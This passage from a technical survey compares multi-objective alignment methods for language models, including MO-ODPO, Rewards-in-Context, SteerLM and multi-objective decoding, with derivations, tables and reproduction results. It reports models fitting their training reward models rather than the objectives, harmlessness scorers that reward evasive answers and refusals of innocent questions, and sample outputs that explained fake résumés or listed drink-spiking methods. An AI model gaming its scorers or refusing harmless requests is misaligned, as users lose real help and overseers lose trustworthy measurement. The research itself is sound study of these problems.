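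Small reward gaps also produce unreliable labels. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tests this on image generators, with six possible pairs for each prompt. Training on the pair with the largest gap helped most, and training on pairs with small gaps made the results worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also reports poor results from small gaps, this time for language models. Training worked best when the rejected answer's reward was about two standard deviations below the average, rather than the lowest available. *DCRM* (2025) points out that two answers often differ in ways unrelated to the task, which is a reason not to simply maximize the gap. MO-ODPO samples only two answers per prompt, so it has no choice of pairs. It could skip near-ties or sample more answers, but this would take more compute.

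### Results with PaLM 2

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, XS and XXS, on an assistant task and a summarization task. The assistant task used Anthropic's dataset, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The summarization task used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with one reward model for the overall quality of a summary and one for whether the post supported what the summary stated. The objectives conflicted in both tasks. In summarization, the quality model scored comprehensive summaries higher, while the factuality model scored short ones higher. The researchers rescaled all rewards to roughly the range from 0 to 1.

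They compared MO-ODPO with four other methods that let a user change the trade-off after training:

- Rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of models trained on single objectives with reinforcement learning.
- Online-DPO soups, which does the same with models trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL, which puts the weights in the prompt, as MO-ODPO does, but trains with reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context, which uses supervised training on reward scores in the prompt.

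All the methods had similar compute budgets. The researchers tested each one at 11 weight settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other.

On both tasks and at both model sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of every other method except online-DPO soups. The soups scored higher on each objective alone and covered a wider range, but MO-ODPO had better trade-offs between those extremes. Gupta and colleagues explain that a model trained on one objective does badly on the other, and averaging two such models doesn't fully fix this. MO-ODPO's 11 points were also evenly spaced along its front, whereas P-MORL's answers changed less with the weights.

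P-MORL is the most informative baseline here because it was trained on the full scores, while MO-ODPO was trained only on their order. Losing the size of the score gaps did no visible harm. One reason may be the weak KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$. At that setting, the exact MORLHF solution would multiply the odds of an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so it too would nearly always give the higher-scoring answer, whether the lead was 0.2 or 0.4.

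Gupta and colleagues also trained separate models at five fixed weightings, using 2.5 times MO-ODPO's compute in total. The single MO-ODPO model did about as well as the separate models trained with online DPO, and better than those trained with reinforcement learning. So using one model for every weighting seems to have sacrificed little performance, and much of MO-ODPO's lead over the reinforcement-learning baselines probably comes from online DPO itself.

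In the same comparison, MODPO produced a strong front on Anthropic's dataset but did poorly on TL;DR. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the two TL;DR reward models were trained on data that differed too much. Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments did not have this problem, because their helpfulness and harmlessness datasets contained the same answers. MO-ODPO avoids part of the problem by scoring the model's own new answers, though a reward model can still be unreliable on text unlike its training data.

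The reward models that scored these fronts also produced the training labels, so higher scores could reflect flaws in those models as well as better answers. One such flaw is a preference for longer answers. When the researchers subtracted 0.002 from the reward for each token, or up to about 0.26 for the longest answers of 128 tokens, MO-ODPO stayed ahead but the fronts moved much closer together, which means that longer answers accounted for part of its lead. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

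Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 answers from the XS models, with the objectives weighted 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. Gemini judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict counted only if both judgments agreed. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one objective and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percent higher than the baselines', with larger gains on the assistant task than on summaries. Its lead was smallest against P-MORL.

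For the assistant task, the judge's results are better evidence than the Pareto fronts because the judge is independent of the reward models. For summaries, Gemini rated conciseness instead of factual support, so its ratings don't show whether a higher weight on factual support makes a summary more faithful to the post.

Sample answers show that the weights steer the model, though imperfectly. Asked how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank, MO-ODPO's model at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 warned against it and listed the risks, while P-MORL's model explained how to fake a résumé. But when a user asked how to spike someone's drink, the MO-ODPO model with the same weights listed methods before adding a warning. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in a prompt guide the answers without guaranteeing the result.

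### Which weights to train on

The first step of the algorithm turns out to matter a good deal. MO-ODPO draws its weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

$$p(w) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{\alpha - 1}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ every weighting is equally likely. Smaller values favour weightings in which one objective has nearly all the weight, and larger values favour roughly equal weights. With two objectives, one gets a weight above 0.8 in about 71 percent of draws at $\alpha = 0.3$, 40 percent at $\alpha = 1$ and 4 percent at $\alpha = 5$ (before rounding).

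Gupta and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 1.5 and found opposite effects on their two tasks. On the assistant task, a model with a low $\alpha$ could give helpful answers or harmless ones but nothing in between, and a higher $\alpha$ made it more steerable. On the summary task, a high $\alpha$ made the answers bunch around a single point on the front, whatever weights the prompt specified. The best values were 1.0 for the assistant task and 0.7 for summaries.

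The labelling rule suggests why no value suits every task. If answer A leads by $a$ on helpfulness and trails by $b$ on harmlessness, the label changes at a helpfulness weight of

$$w^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In the worked example, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, so $w^* = 0.6$. If the harmlessness gap were typically four times the helpfulness gap, the label would change at 0.8. At $\alpha = 5$, the helpfulness weight is above 0.8 in only 2 percent of draws, so almost every label would favour the more harmless answer, and training would do little to make the model's answers depend on the weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight is above 0.8 in 30 percent of draws. A trainer rarely knows the typical gaps in advance, and they can shift as the model's answers change.

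In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park found the same sensitivity in models trained with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's dataset. Of the $\alpha$ values they compared (0.5, 1 and 5), 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, trains models to be steered in the same way, but uses explicit rewards and adjusts the distribution of weights during training.

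### A failed reproduction

Lee, Cho and Park also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, but their models did not learn to follow the weights. They had no runnable code from the original, so they wrote their own version. They kept the DPO loss, the prompt format and the method for making pairs, and rescaled the rewards to roughly 0 to 1. They tried three learning rates, three values of $\alpha$ and two of $\beta$, and chose the settings on validation data.

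The resulting fronts stayed collapsed, with all weight settings giving similar scores. Over four epochs, further training improved the scores slightly but didn't spread them out. This happened for both pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness. The two groups of researchers used different models and data, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

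| | Gupta and colleagues | Lee, Cho and Park |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned PaLM 2, XS and XXS | Llama 2 7B |
| Parameters trained | All | LoRA adapter |
| Prompts | Anthropic's dataset; TL;DR | BeaverTails |
| Reward models | PaLM 2 XS | GPT-2 large; a humour classifier |
| Epochs | 2 | 4 |
| Front | Wide, evenly spaced | Collapsed |

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the way MO-ODPO makes its labels. The loss uses only which of two answers has the higher weighted score, so the weights have no effect unless the model already writes pairs in which each answer is better on a different objective. Even then, the weights don't change the label if the two answers are nearly the same. The rewards also need a common scale, because otherwise the reward that varies most decides every label. Lee and colleagues conclude that the width of the front depends mainly on how steerable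 the starting model is. They present the collapse as a property of their setting, not of the method.

Some of their other measurements support this explanation. Putting different weights in the prompt barely changed the untrained starting model's answers. A model trained with MAESTRO covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it had not trained on.

But MO-ODPO needs two answers to the same prompt that the scorers rank differently, not a starting model that responds to the weights. The evidence about such pairs is less favourable to the explanation. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked only 26.1 percent of pairs of the starting model's answers in the same order. For humour and helpfulness, the figure was 35.6 percent. In the remaining 74 and 64 percent of pairs, some change in the weights would have reversed the label. Lee and colleagues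 don't say whether both answers in each pair were to the same prompt, as they would be in MO-ODPO, so the share of useful training pairs could be lower.

Rescaling may not have solved the problem of unequal rewards either. It gives two rewards the same overall range, but each reward's influence on the labels depends on the typical gap between its scores for two answers to the same prompt. If the humour classifier scored the two answers almost identically in most pairs and very differently in a few, helpfulness would still decide most of the labels.

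The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because MAESTRO produced a wide front with the same starting model, the same reward models and the same kind of adapter. One difference is that MAESTRO learns from the size of the rewards. Another is that its prompt describes each objective and includes instructions for using the weights, while MO-ODPO's prompt gives only names and numbers. Removing those descriptions from MAESTRO narrowed its front at the extremes. Losing the size of the reward gaps is therefore a plausible cause, but in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, online DPO responded to the weights better than reinforcement learning did, with the same prompt format for both.

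Lee and colleagues also point out that PaLM 2 is a larger model and that Gupta and colleagues trained all its parameters. Size alone is an unconvincing explanation, since the smaller XXS model also had a strong front. Online DPO also made MOSLIM, a seven-billion-parameter model, at least partly steerable. MOSLIM takes target levels instead of weights, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 34,000 prompts. Apart from the one failure that Lee and colleagues report, no one has tested whether a LoRA adapter is enough for MO-ODPO.

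Lee and colleagues' failed runs may have been too short, even at four epochs. On TL;DR, MO-ODPO's front was still narrow after one epoch and widened considerably with more training, and Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the assistant task. BeaverTails has about 30,000 training prompts, compared with 161,000 in Anthropic's dataset, so four epochs on BeaverTails cover about 120,000 prompts, fewer than one epoch on Anthropic's data. If Gupta and colleagues used all of that data, the failed runs may have stopped before the point at which the original front widened. The front didn't widen at all over the four epochs, which counts against this explanation but not decisively.

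Separating these explanations would require changing one row of the table at a time, for example by training all of Llama 2's parameters on BeaverTails. Before committing to MO-ODPO, a developer can run a small test by sampling two answers to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them, and counting how many labels change when the helpfulness weight moves from 0.2 to 0.8. If very few change, the model will learn little from the weights in the prompt.

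## Rewards-in-Context: supervised training on reward scores in the prompt

MO-ODPO uses reward scores only to decide which of two answers is better. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) instead writes the scores into the prompt and trains the model to produce the answer that earned them. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as an alternative to MORLHF that takes less compute. RiC uses neither a DPO loss nor reinforcement learning, and it doesn't need pairs of answers. After training, a user asks for high scores in the prompt, and the model generates an answer intended to earn them.

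### SteerLM, an earlier version of the idea

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia had already trained a model to answer prompts that list ratings from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, toxicity and humour. They first trained an attribute prediction model, a language model that reads a conversation and writes out its ratings. They used it to rate a second dataset that had no ratings, then trained the main model on all the rated answers. Finally, they had the main model write answers to prompts that asked for a quality of 9, rated these with the prediction model, and trained the main model on the new answers and their predicted ratings.

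With ratings in the prompt, a model can learn from bad answers without learning to give them by default. On 80 test questions, with answers judged by GPT-4, a 43-billion-parameter model trained without ratings reached 79.7 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's score. Adding human ratings to the same training data raised this to 96.2 percent. Steering was less impressive, since an automatic toxicity score rose only from 0.063 to 0.104 when Dong and colleagues raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 on 100 provocative prompts.

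Nvidia continued to develop the method. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 13-billion-parameter predictor. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original training does not explicitly make the answers match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 therefore samples several answers from the trained model and uses a KL loss to move the model towards the distribution implied by the requested ratings.

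RiC is structured much like SteerLM, but Dong and colleagues wanted SteerLM to give good answers with adjustable attributes, while Yang and colleagues wanted RiC to produce a Pareto front. RiC also uses finer scores. When it generates new answers, its prompts specify score combinations near the front, whereas SteerLM's prompts use only combinations of ratings that already occur in its training data.

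### Training on scored answers

The first stage is offline. Each of the $N$ reward models scores every answer in the dataset. The trainer rescales each objective's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, rounds them to one decimal place, and adds them to the end of the prompt with a marker for each objective. An answer that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on helpfulness and 0.4 below on harmlessness gets the numbers 1.5 and −0.4. The model then trains to predict the answer, one token at a time:

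$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, r_1(x,y), \dots, r_N(x,y),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimum of this loss is easy to describe. Let $p_D(y \mid x)$ be the dataset's distribution of answers to a prompt, and let $R$ be a list of requested scores. The trained model is then

$$\pi(y \mid x, R) = \frac{p_D(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) = R]}{P_D(R \mid x)}$$

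where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer has exactly those scores and 0 otherwise. In words, the model imitates the answers in the dataset that earned $R$. MORLHF and DPO make high-reward answers more likely than they were under the reference model, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. RiC has no $\beta$ and no built-in preference for high rewards. Whether its answers are good depends on which scores the user requests.

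The formula is undefined when no answer in the data has the requested scores, since the denominator is then zero. A real network will still produce an output by generalizing from other scores and prompts.

RiC also needs scores to be comparable across prompts, which reward models fitted to preference pairs don't guarantee. Rescaling the scores over the whole dataset doesn't remove any differences between prompts. If every answer to a dangerous question scores low on harmlessness, the model learns to associate low scores partly with dangerous questions.

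### New answers near the front

Most answers in an ordinary dataset have middling scores. In Anthropic's dataset, Yang and colleagues found few answers that scored high on both helpfulness and harmlessness. RiC's online stage adds answers near the Pareto front in three steps.

1. The trainer picks 20,000 training prompts at random and gives each a set of target rewards. All the objectives but one get their maximum value, and the remaining one gets a random value from its range.
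2. The model writes an answer to each prompt with these targets.
3. The reward models score the new answers, and a filter removes the weak ones before the model trains on the rest.

The filter, multi-objective rejection sampling, discards an answer only if it scores at or below a threshold on every objective. Yang and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile. If two objectives' scores were independent, the filter would remove 49 percent of answers ($0.7 \times 0.7$). The filter keeps any answer in the top 30 percent for helpfulness, however harmful it is. Keeping a harmful answer does less damage than it would in ordinary supervised training, because it enters the training data with its low harmlessness score attached.

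As in SteerLM, the new training prompt contains the scores that the answer earned, which may differ from the scores requested in step 1. If the trainer asks for 4 and 4 and the answer gets 1.8 and 0.3, the model trains on that answer with 1.8 and 0.3 in the prompt, so a failed attempt still provides a correct example. But the model never trains on a prompt that asks for 4 and 4 unless it has already written an answer that earned those scores.

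Yang and colleagues ran the online stage for two rounds on two of their tasks and skipped it on the others, where offline training had worked well enough. Each round also reused original answers, half as many as the new ones. In their comparisons, generating new answers accounted for most of the stage's benefit. The filter added a little, and the original answers made no clear difference.

### From weights to target rewards

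Users think in terms of priorities, but RiC's prompt needs scores. The last stage converts one into the other. An obvious rule gives each objective a target in proportion to its weight:

$$f_i(w_i) = w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min}$$

This sets the targets too low. With equal weights on two objectives, both targets are halfway up their ranges, even if the model could score higher on both.

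For a better rule, Yang and colleagues start from a simplified optimization problem. Let $z_i$ be the reward on objective $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They maximize $\sum_i w_i z_i$ under the constraint

$$\Big(\sum_i (\lambda_i z_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} \le 1$$

The constraint is an assumption about the shape of the front. With two objectives and both $\lambda_i = 1$, $p = 2$ makes the front a quarter circle. As $p$ grows, the front bulges towards the corner where both rewards are at their maximum, and at $p = \infty$ it reaches that corner. The objectives then don't conflict, and the solution is to request the maximum for every reward, whatever the weights.

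That would leave the user with no control, so Yang and colleagues increase $\lambda_i$ for any objective whose weight is below an equal share, $1/N$. The resulting rule for $p = \infty$, which they used in their main experiments, is

$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min} & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

Suppose two objectives both have rewards from −2 to 3, and the user gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first weight is above one half, so the first objective's target is the maximum, 3. The second objective's target is $2 \times 0.2 \times 5 - 2 = 0$. The table compares the three rules for this range.

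| Weights | Targets, proportional rule | Targets, $p = 2$ | Targets, $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 and −1 | 2.85 and −0.79 | 3 and 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 2.16 and 0.77 | 3 and 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.54 and 1.54 | 3 and 3 |

In tests, the rules for $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$ produced very similar fronts, and both did better than the proportional rule. This suggests that asking for higher rewards helps, but that the model does not follow the exact numbers closely, since targets of 1.54 and 3 should otherwise have led to clearly different answers.

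The $p = \infty$ rule also loses information when there are more than two objectives. With three, weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both give the first two objectives their maximum targets and the third its minimum, so the targets don't show which of the first two the user cares about more.

### Targets that no answer has reached

At equal weights, the rule sets the requested score for every objective to its maximum. The highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores usually come from different answers, and when the objectives conflict, there may be no answer that reaches both. The prompt then contains a pair of scores that did not appear together in the model's training data.

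Answers that score high on both harmlessness and helpfulness are rare. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park measured a rank correlation of −0.65 between the two scores on Anthropic's dataset, using the same two public reward models as Yang and colleagues. If the scores followed a normal distribution with that correlation, then by a rough calculation fewer than one answer in a million would be 2 or more standard deviations above average on both, and the dataset has only about 160,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues took the ends of each score range from the extremes of 50,000 draws from a normal distribution, about −4 and 4, so equal weights put target scores of roughly 4 and 4 in the prompt.

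The model has to extrapolate. For a single objective, Yang and colleagues found that the measured reward rose with the requested one, and they suggest that the model can somewhat exceed the scores in its training data. When two objectives conflict, a high score on one always comes with a low score on the other in the training data, so the data don't determine what the model should do when the prompt requests high scores on both. It might write an unusually good answer, follow only one of the scores, or write a vague answer.

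In one published sample, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model explains which fake documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gives a vague answer with ordinary advice about applying for jobs, including bringing proof of identity, and never mentions that the identity is fake.

Other researchers have also requested the maximum score on every objective. For its baselines of this type, *MetaAligner* (2024) sets each of three objectives on Anthropic's dataset to its highest value in the training data (4.19, 3.03 and 1.58). This tests the methods where they probably have the least data. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a DPO experiment in which the prompt contained each answer's reward during training and the maximum reward of 1.0 at test time. The model still gave some toxic or unreadable answers, although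 the maximum reward was supposed to mean that an answer was safe and readable.

When two objectives are positively correlated, the difficult requests are at the ends of the range instead of the middle. Yang and colleagues found no clear front when they tried RiC with two general reward models whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, or with the length and reading difficulty of summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. They suggest that the model learned the correlation and then responded mainly to one of the rewards. The mapping from weights to requested scores may have contributed, because putting all the weight on one objective requests about 4 on it and −4 on the other, and two scores that usually rise together will almost never be that far apart.

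Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, argue that a prompt full of decimals is an unreliable control because language models are poor at judging fine numerical differences. Their method first trains a library of functions that each combine the rewards in a different non-linear way. It then labels each training answer with a symbol for the function under which that answer ranks highest relative to other answers, and the model learns what each symbol stands for. A user can rate a few example answers, and the system picks the function whose outputs come closest to those ratings.

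Cheng and colleagues report better Pareto fronts than RiC's and a user study that favoured their method. Another advantage is that every symbol used in training comes with real answers that received it, but users can choose only symbols from the library. Yang and colleagues had criticized SteerLM's use of a small set of discrete ratings, arguing that it makes it harder for a model to extrapolate to higher rewards.

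### Which scorers RiC needs, and when

RiC needs a reward model or another scorer for every objective during training, which is one more than MODPO needs. The scorers rate the whole dataset in the offline stage and every new answer in the online stage. They are no longer needed after training. Generating answers then requires only one language model, the preference weights and the stored range of each reward, so the trade-off can be changed without further training.

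Adding an objective takes more work because the developer has to score all the existing answers with the new scorer, add the new score to every prompt and retrain the model. The old scores remain valid, and the longer prompts add little compute to a training run.

RiC accepts almost any signal as a reward, including a length count or a classifier's output, because the score goes directly into the prompt. These scores preserve the size of the difference between two answers, which a preference label omits. RiC can also learn from a dataset with only one answer per prompt. However, a user who requests a high harmlessness score has no guarantee that the answer will reach it. Yang and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could request a low score, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

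### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two text tasks. The assistant task used Anthropic's dataset and public reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The Reddit summarization task used two reward models for general preference and one for faithfulness to the post. On 2,000 test prompts, they compared RiC with rewarded soups and with MORLHF at five weightings.

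RiC had the best front on all four pairs of objectives tested, and MORLHF came second on the assistant task. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally, RiC gave the most balanced scores. It also worked with models of one and three billion parameters, though larger models generally did better. MODPO, which was included for two of the pairs, had a weaker front on the assistant task and failed to balance the objectives on the summary task.

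RiC's lead was largest on summaries, but there the methods didn't start from the same model. RiC trained the original Llama 2 model directly, which already scored high on faithfulness. MORLHF and rewarded soups began with a round of ordinary supervised training, which lowered that score, and neither fully recovered it. Yang and colleagues give this difference as the likely reason for RiC's large gain, so its lead partly reflects the faithfulness the other two methods lost in the extra round.

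The saving in compute on the assistant task was large.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, five weightings | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded soups, two objectives | 622.7 |
| RiC, offline stage only | 54.0 |
| RiC, one online round | 103.6 |
| RiC, two online rounds | 153.2 |

RiC, including both online rounds, took about 10 percent of MORLHF's GPU hours. The percentage depends on how many weightings the developer wants, because each one adds about 295 GPU hours to MORLHF and none to RiC. It would be about 52 percent for one weighting and about 5 percent for 11.

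RiC's compute relative to MORLHF also depends on the dataset. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on BeaverTails, RiC took 20.12 GPU hours and 11 MORLHF runs took 101.94, or about 9.3 each. RiC therefore used about twice the GPU time of one MORLHF run, whereas in the original experiments it used half. This is probably because MORLHF trains for one pass over the prompts, and BeaverTails has less than a fifth as many as Anthropic's dataset, while RiC's offline stage always runs for 20,000 steps.

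Yang and colleagues also applied RiC's offline stage to an image generator, using one reward for beauty and another for how small the image file is after compression. Changing the weights on the two rewards made the images more detailed or plainer, and the trained model scored higher than the original on both rewards.

In all these experiments, the same reward models supplied the training scores and graded the answers. The fronts are therefore good evidence that RiC can hit target scores on a given reward model, but they don't measure how much users would prefer the answers.

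### A front that stops improving

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta and colleagues used RiC as one of the baselines for MO-ODPO. They trained it for six epochs offline and for two online rounds of two epochs each. They found that its Pareto front was competitive but plateaued quickly.

On the summary task, RiC's front was already wide after one epoch, when MO-ODPO's was still narrow. But RiC's rewards were lower, and further training did little to raise them. The pattern was similar on the assistant task.

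Gupta and colleagues suggest that supervised training itself may be the cause, and the formula for RiC's ideal model supports this. Once the model has learned which answers go with which scores, training on the same data again improves it little. It can improve further only by generating better answers, and RiC does this in a few large batches, keeping the model fixed during each one. MO-ODPO generates new answers at every step. Its loss also makes the worse answer less likely, whereas RiC's loss never directly lowers the probability of an answer that misses its target.

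If this is right, more online rounds would help RiC more than longer training on each one. Yang and colleagues saw gains from their online rounds but stopped at two.

### Rescoring the answers with other reward models

Lee and colleagues also tested RiC as a baseline for MAESTRO. The table shows the hypervolume of each baseline's front, averaged over five runs. Larger values are better. The first two pairs are from BeaverTails and the third is from Reddit summaries.

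| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

RiC again beat rewarded soups on summaries but did worse on BeaverTails, unlike in the original experiments on Anthropic's dataset. These scores came from the reward models used in training.

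Lee and colleagues then scored the answers each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. On both BeaverTails and Anthropic's dataset, RiC's front dropped well inside the fronts of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC had fitted the particular reward models instead of the objectives those models represent.

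On Anthropic's dataset, the harmlessness model used in training gives high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the new model gives those refusals low scores. This mismatch hurt every method at high harmlessness weights. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the fairer test because most of its prompts are harmful enough that refusing is the right response.

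The finding fits how RiC is trained. A number in the prompt stands for the score that a particular reward model would give, and the model learns which features of an answer go with that score. If the reward model scores evasive answers highly, asking for high harmlessness amounts to asking for evasion. The samples from Yang and colleagues already showed signs of this. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model often replied that it didn't understand the question, and when asked about the fake identity it repeatedly asked the user to explain. Few people would prefer these harmless replies to a clear refusal.

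High targets make the problem worse. Suppose two scorers of the same objective produce scores that follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Answers that get a 2 from the first scorer will average 1 from the second, because the rest of the first score comes from features that the second scorer doesn't reward. This gap grows in absolute terms as the user requests a higher score.

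But reinforcement learning also selects answers for their scores, so this argument doesn't explain why RiC fell further than the other methods. Lee and colleagues think it did because RiC trains directly on the scorers' values, which ties it most closely to those scorers, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Part of the gap also existed before the rescoring, since RiC had the smallest hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails even under the original reward models. The new scorers are also imperfect models, with only one for each objective and no human ratings to settle disagreements between scorers.

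A developer who uses RiC should hold out at least one scorer per objective from training and use the held-out scorers to check the finished model's Pareto front. If the front is good only under the training scorers, more online rounds with those scorers are unlikely to help, because they would fit the model more closely to them.

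## Using DPO-trained models as reward models

MODPO, MO-ODPO and Rewards-in-Context all rely on scorers. A DPO-trained model can serve as the scorer because its implicit reward assigns a number to any answer. The margins in MODPO's safety experiments already came from such a model. A trainer could go further by training one DPO model per objective and combining them only when a user asks a question. This would require preference labels for each objective, but no explicit reward model at any stage.

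### Multiplying the models' probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive how to combine the models. Suppose each model $\pi_i$ is optimal for its own reward $r_i$, and all the models share the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, each reward is then $\beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Putting the weighted sum of these rewards into the exact solution for MORLHF gives

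$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \prod_i \Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

The reference model cancels in the last step because the weights add up to one. So the best model for any weighting comes from raising each single-objective model's probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the products to add up to one.

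Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A helpfulness model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and a harmlessness model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the product is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.283$ for A and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.424$ for B, which rescales to 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging the implicit rewards gives the same result. With $\beta = 1$, A's reward is higher than B's by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ on helpfulness and lower by $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ on harmlessness. The average difference is −0.41, so A's probability is $\sigma(-0.41) \approx 0.4$.

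Averaging the two models' probabilities would instead give 0.45 and 0.55, which is also the target of loss weighting in this example. Like MORLHF, the product averages rewards, so it would treat the earlier poison example the same way if the harmlessness model has learned how large the gap is.

A difference in $\beta$ between the models distorts the weights. If the trainer used half the $\beta$ for the harmlessness model, that model would move twice as far from the reference model for the same reward, and harmlessness would count for twice its assigned weight in the product.

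The KL penalty is essential here because, without it, each model would put all its probability on the answer that scores highest on its objective, and its probabilities would not show how the other answers rank. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two objectives and four answers. The best answer for each objective scores 1 on that objective and −1 on the other, a third answer scores 0.5 on both, and a fourth scores 0 on both. The third answer is best when the objectives are weighted equally. But models trained without a penalty give the third and fourth answers zero probability, so no way of combining the models could distinguish them.

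### Multi-Objective Decoding

Rescaling the product exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, applies the formula to one token at a time. Every model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and MOD picks the next token with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{s} \sum_i w_i \log \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})$$

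It adds this token to the answer and repeats the step.

The result is approximate even if every model is perfect. Under the exact product, the probability of a next token $s$ depends on everything that could follow it:

$$\pi_w(s \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i} \;\times\; \sum_{c} \prod_i \pi_i(c \mid x, y_{<t}, s)^{w_i}$$

where $c$ runs over all possible continuations. MOD keeps the first factor and drops the second. The second factor equals 1 when the models agree on how the answer should continue, and it shrinks as they disagree. Suppose both models give the opening words "Sorry" and "Sure" equal probability. After "Sorry" they agree completely. After "Sure", the helpfulness model gives instructions 90 percent of the time and a warning 10 percent of the time, while the harmlessness model does the reverse. With equal weights, the second factor is 1 for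 "Sorry" and 0.6 for "Sure". The exact product would open with "Sure" 37.5 percent of the time, but MOD's rule rates the two openings equally.

Shi and colleagues list this approximation among their limitations. *MAVIS* (2025) addresses it with a value model for each objective, which estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out, but it trains these models on explicit rewards. DPO's labels apply only to whole answers, yet researchers often use the trained model to calculate a separate reward for each token, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes.

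MOD also takes more compute per answer, because every token needs one forward pass per objective. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD with two objectives, compared with 0.05 for a single model. The models also have to be in memory together, though using LoRA adapters on one shared model reduces the memory needed. Training takes little compute if it uses DPO. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a DPO model took three hours to train with two workers, and a reinforcement-learning model took 18 hours with three, though on different tasks.

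In return, the user can change the weights for every question without training. A developer can add an objective by collecting preference pairs for it and training one more DPO model, without changing the existing models. DPO soups allow both with only one forward pass per token, but averaging parameters is fragile. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this by reversing the signs of two sets of parameters in a model's last layers. The signs cancel, so the model's own answers stay the same, but averaging it with another model works noticeably worse. MOD uses only the models' outputs, so the change doesn't affect it.

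### Results with DPO-trained models

MOD's best-known result, a 12.8 percent improvement over parameter averaging on three objectives, comes from models trained with reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues also ran three experiments with DPO models.

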